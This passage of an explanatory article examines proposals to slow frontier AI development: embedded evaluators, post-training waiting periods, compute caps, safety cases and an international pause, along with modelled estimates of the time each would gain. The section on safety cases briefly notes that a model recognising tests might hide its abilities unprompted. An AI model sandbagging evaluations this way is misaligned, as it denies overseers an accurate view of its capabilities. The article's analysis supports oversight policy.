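Amodei's essay also proposes five principles for an American law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how soon developers could use new models to build stronger ones, and hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

Huamani and Chan explain what Amodei means by access like an employee's. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and they would stay, instead of visiting for a week before each release. The arrangement would work roughly like this:

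1. The developer assesses the risks of a new frontier model each time it begins training the model or using it internally. The assessment covers alignment, monitoring and security.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that the government licenses, test the model themselves.
3. The embedded evaluators check whether the developer's safety practices are adequate and whether they work as the developer describes.
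4. The developer publicly discloses any serious incident that the model causes.

Evaluators don't create a delay by themselves, but they make promises to wait easier to believe. For example, an evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm that pretraining had not quietly started in December.

A company could defeat the system by choosing evaluators who rarely object, keeping awkward discussions out of written messages, or declining to renew a critical team's contract. It could also use a confidentiality agreement to keep a finding from the public, as OpenAI's agreement with METR would have allowed.

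Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told Huamani and Chan that until companies make firm public commitments, independent auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". The law could reduce this dependence on companies by letting an agency appoint the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers. The evaluators would also need a protected way to report to the agency without the company's approval.

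### Waiting periods

Developers already use AI to help build AI, in tasks ranging from cleaning data to writing code. In the extreme case, a model would design and train its successor without human involvement or understanding, and that successor would do the same. Amodei thinks AI may be capable of this in the near future and that no company should allow it. He proposes a waiting period to separate ordinary help from a runaway process.

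Under his proposal, a developer that built a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. In the meantime, staff could test the model and study its alignment, and older models could keep helping with research.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's own delay lasts 14 days and begins when it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic calls the delay an experiment and may lengthen it. The Straits Times took the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of how much investors and rivals limit what a company will do alone.

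To enforce the rule, the developer would have to record who used the new model and for what, and the evaluators would need to read those records. There are several ways around it:

- **Small steps.** A developer could improve its model a little every week, so that no single version counted as significantly more capable than the last.
- **An early clock.** It could declare a model finished, start the waiting period, and continue improving the model under another name.
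- **Copying.** It could train an older, permitted model on the new model's answers, then use the older one for research.
- **Mislabelled work.** An engineer could ask the new model to fix a slow piece of software for customers, then use the same fix to speed up training.

An agency could make the first two tricks harder by measuring each model, whatever its name, against the strongest one already cleared for research. Mislabelled work is harder to stop because the same code often serves both purposes.

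### Caps on research compute

Besides waiting periods, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project support caps on the compute that developers may use for AI research and development. A developer could still use the rest of its chips to serve customers. The group thinks caps are more promising than Amodei's plan to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. A cap could work as follows:

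1. The developer declares all the compute it owns or rents.
2. It labels each large job as capability research, safety research or service to customers.
3. Inspectors compare the labels with records of what the chips actually ran.
4. Once the developer reaches its limit, it has to stop capability research until the next accounting period.

Caps appeal mainly because inspectors can count chips without deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. Caps can also gain a lot of time. In Gan's scenario, the strict cap causes a year's delay.

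A dishonest developer could describe capability research as safety research, since both involve training and testing models. It could also rent chips through another company or in another country. Inspectors would then see only part of the work unless cloud suppliers had to report their large customers.

A fixed cap would restrict even an honest developer's research less each year. If better methods made each unit of compute three times as useful every year, as in the earlier example of a pause, the same cap would allow three times as much research after one year. If the cap were a percentage of the developer's compute, and that compute also grew fourfold, it would allow twelve times as much. The regulator would have to keep tightening the cap, and the industry would probably resist each time.

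### Release only after proof of safety

Amodei would rather let the government block a model's release, internal use or further training if the model reached a certain level of capability without a matching improvement in safeguards. The developer would have to make a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Outside experts would examine it before officials decided.

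How long this would delay deployment depends on whether the developer must prove that a model is safe or the government must prove that it is dangerous. Suppose tests show only that the chance of a serious accident is between 0.1% and 10%, and officials consider anything above 1% unacceptable. The developer would have to wait under the first rule but could go ahead under the second. Amodei's wording, which lets the government block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public", seems closer to the second rule. He also wants a well-defined process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

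Lifland thinks officials will have to make disputed judgements while the science of measuring these risks is immature. He still wants the government to have the power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. But his group doesn't think safety cases should currently set the pace of AI.

A developer could evade the rule by training a model to do well on the safety tests officials use. It could also make the model appear to fall just below the capability threshold by testing it with weak tools or too little computing time. A model that recognised the tests might hide its abilities without anyone asking it to. Testers would need to vary their methods and try hard to draw out everything a model can do.

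OpenAI followed a voluntary version of this approach in August, when it slowed Astra, at least for a time, because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking skill.

### A pause agreed between countries

Amodei's September essay describes several levels of international agreement, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Countries ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
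2. They test models for dangers such as cyberattacks before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They limit how fast AI may improve itself.
4. They substantially slow AI development as a whole, or pause it.

He argues that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast," and that doing so could make everyone much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

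A limit on self-improvement would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Satellite photographs can show missile silos, but not whether engineers in a data centre are using last month's model or last year's. Governments might agree to a limit on self-improvement sooner than to a pause, because they would give up less. But a full stop to large training runs would be easier to check, because inspectors can look for large groups of chips running together. Each government would need to declare its data centres, admit the other's inspectors and track sales of new chips.

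A government that wanted to cheat on a pause could hide a data centre, split a training run among several small sites, or steal a finished model. It could also continue research on methods, using too little compute for anyone to notice, then move quickly when the pause ended.

Some researchers who propose such a pause concede that it would forgo benefits, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and that inspections could leak secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely.

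### The estimates of time gained

In December 2026 Lifland published estimates of how much the postponement and the waiting periods would delay dangerous AI. The estimates are medians from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, so under the model each delay is about as likely to be longer than estimated as shorter.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
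| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

Full automation of research here means AI as good at the work as the best human researchers.

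#### Why six weeks can shrink to a few days

The postponement gains so little time in the model because research and development continue during it. Delaying one step delays the final result only to the extent that other steps have to wait for it. If a builder delivers the windows for a house six weeks late, but the walls take another five weeks anyway, the house is finished only one week late.

Better methods also recover some of the lost time. If they make compute three times as useful each year, a training run that starts six weeks later needs about 12% less compute for the same result. A run that would have taken 90 days then takes about 79, so the model is ready 31 days late instead of 42. This doesn't include the benefit of what researchers learn about post-training during the delay. They can also use the idle chips for experiments or to improve an existing model.

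And a new pretrained model is only one source of progress. Developers can get much stronger abilities from an old one through post-training.

The postponement could still be useful, because it gave security engineers six weeks to protect Anthropic's systems before the next run began. If they used those weeks well, the next model will be harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later, as Lifland estimates. Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the size of the delay, because six weeks can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing when the industry as a whole develops dangerous capabilities.

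#### Why a shorter wait can gain more

A waiting period applies to every new model, so the delays add up. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers keep using the old model and do work that would have taken about nine days with the new one, so they lose a little under five days. Three such waits would delay their research by 14 days, and six would delay it by 28.

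Those totals happen to match Lifland's estimates for the 14-day rule, but the speed-up of 1.5 is only an assumption. The loss from each wait depends heavily on it:

| How much the new model speeds up research | Time lost in a 14-day wait | Time lost in a 75-day wait |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 7 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 25 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 50 days |

The rule therefore burdens developers little when new models barely help with research, and much more when AI begins to improve itself quickly. That is useful in a safeguard against runaway progress, but it also gives developers the strongest reason to cheat when the rule is most needed.

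Even the stronger version falls short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for alignment work. On these medians, a 60- to 90-day rule gains at most about five months. In the estimates for white-collar work, each day of waiting gains a little under two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, the agency would have to raise the waiting period to about seven months to gain a year. Lifland calls the proposed length a good first step and wants a longer wait.

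#### How uncertain the model is

Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high and that each median comes from a wide range of results. The model's assumptions about the 60- to 90-day rule are also generous. In the model, the rule starts in January 2027, before Congress could realistically pass one, and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. Amodei's version would cover only models significantly more capable than earlier ones. A real rule would probably gain less time unless the agency lengthened the delay.

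Lifland and his colleagues suspect that the model slightly underestimates how much time the postponement gains. Even if the true gain were five times as large, it would be about two weeks.

The estimates also depend on forecasts of how much AI will speed up research, which nobody can yet measure well. The estimates are more reliable for comparing measures than for predicting dates. Repeatedly delaying the use of new models probably gains more time than delaying a single training run, if developers keep doing it as models grow stronger.

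If only one company waits, the delay gains no more time than that company's lead. Suppose Anthropic would build a dangerous model first and OpenAI would build one a month later. If Anthropic delays by three months, the world gains only one month before OpenAI's model arrives. Any further gain depends on OpenAI waiting too.

### What companies and governments have adopted

Embedded evaluators have spread furthest. In September Anthropic committed to them without waiting for its rivals, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR. Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. He also welcomes a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. It could help contain an accident, but it doesn't slow AI development in either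 country.

Altman has said that companies don't need to wait for a law, or an exemption from competition law, before they act on safety. OpenAI's two halts support his claim for a company acting alone. Agreeing on a common pace with other companies is legally harder, and Amodei has asked the government to grant waivers for it.

Amodei's five principles are an early outline for a law, while the bills he names aim to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists these bills as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and supports all three based on what he knows of them. If they kept advanced chips out of China, they would lengthen the American lead and give American companies more time to wait, but would not require them to use it.

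Lotz expects the coming change in the balance of power in Washington to strengthen calls for restrictions. Congress is divided over preemption, the use of federal law to stop states from passing their own laws. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants people to keep their right to sue, so that a company could still be liable for careless harm even if it had followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he would accept federal preemption in areas such as labelling AI content.

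The Trump administration has favoured light regulation, partly to stay ahead of China. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a coordinated slowdown is possible in theory but currently "highly unrealistic". She suggested that governments could instead hold companies responsible for the risks they create and limit data centres' access to electricity and water. Limits on electricity and water would slow both careful and careless developers and reduce the compute available for safety research and customers.

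Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a handful of powerful companies in one country set shared standards and decide how fast the technology may advance, protected by a waiver from competition law. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with those companies. His objection applies much less to a waiting period that a public agency sets and enforces than to one that the leading companies negotiate among themselves.

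Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that the plan asks too little of the companies. He thinks Amodei has to believe that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because otherwise Anthropic could not justify racing in order to set a good example. He considers Anthropic's standards still "woefully inadequate", so rivals that copied them would not be safe either.
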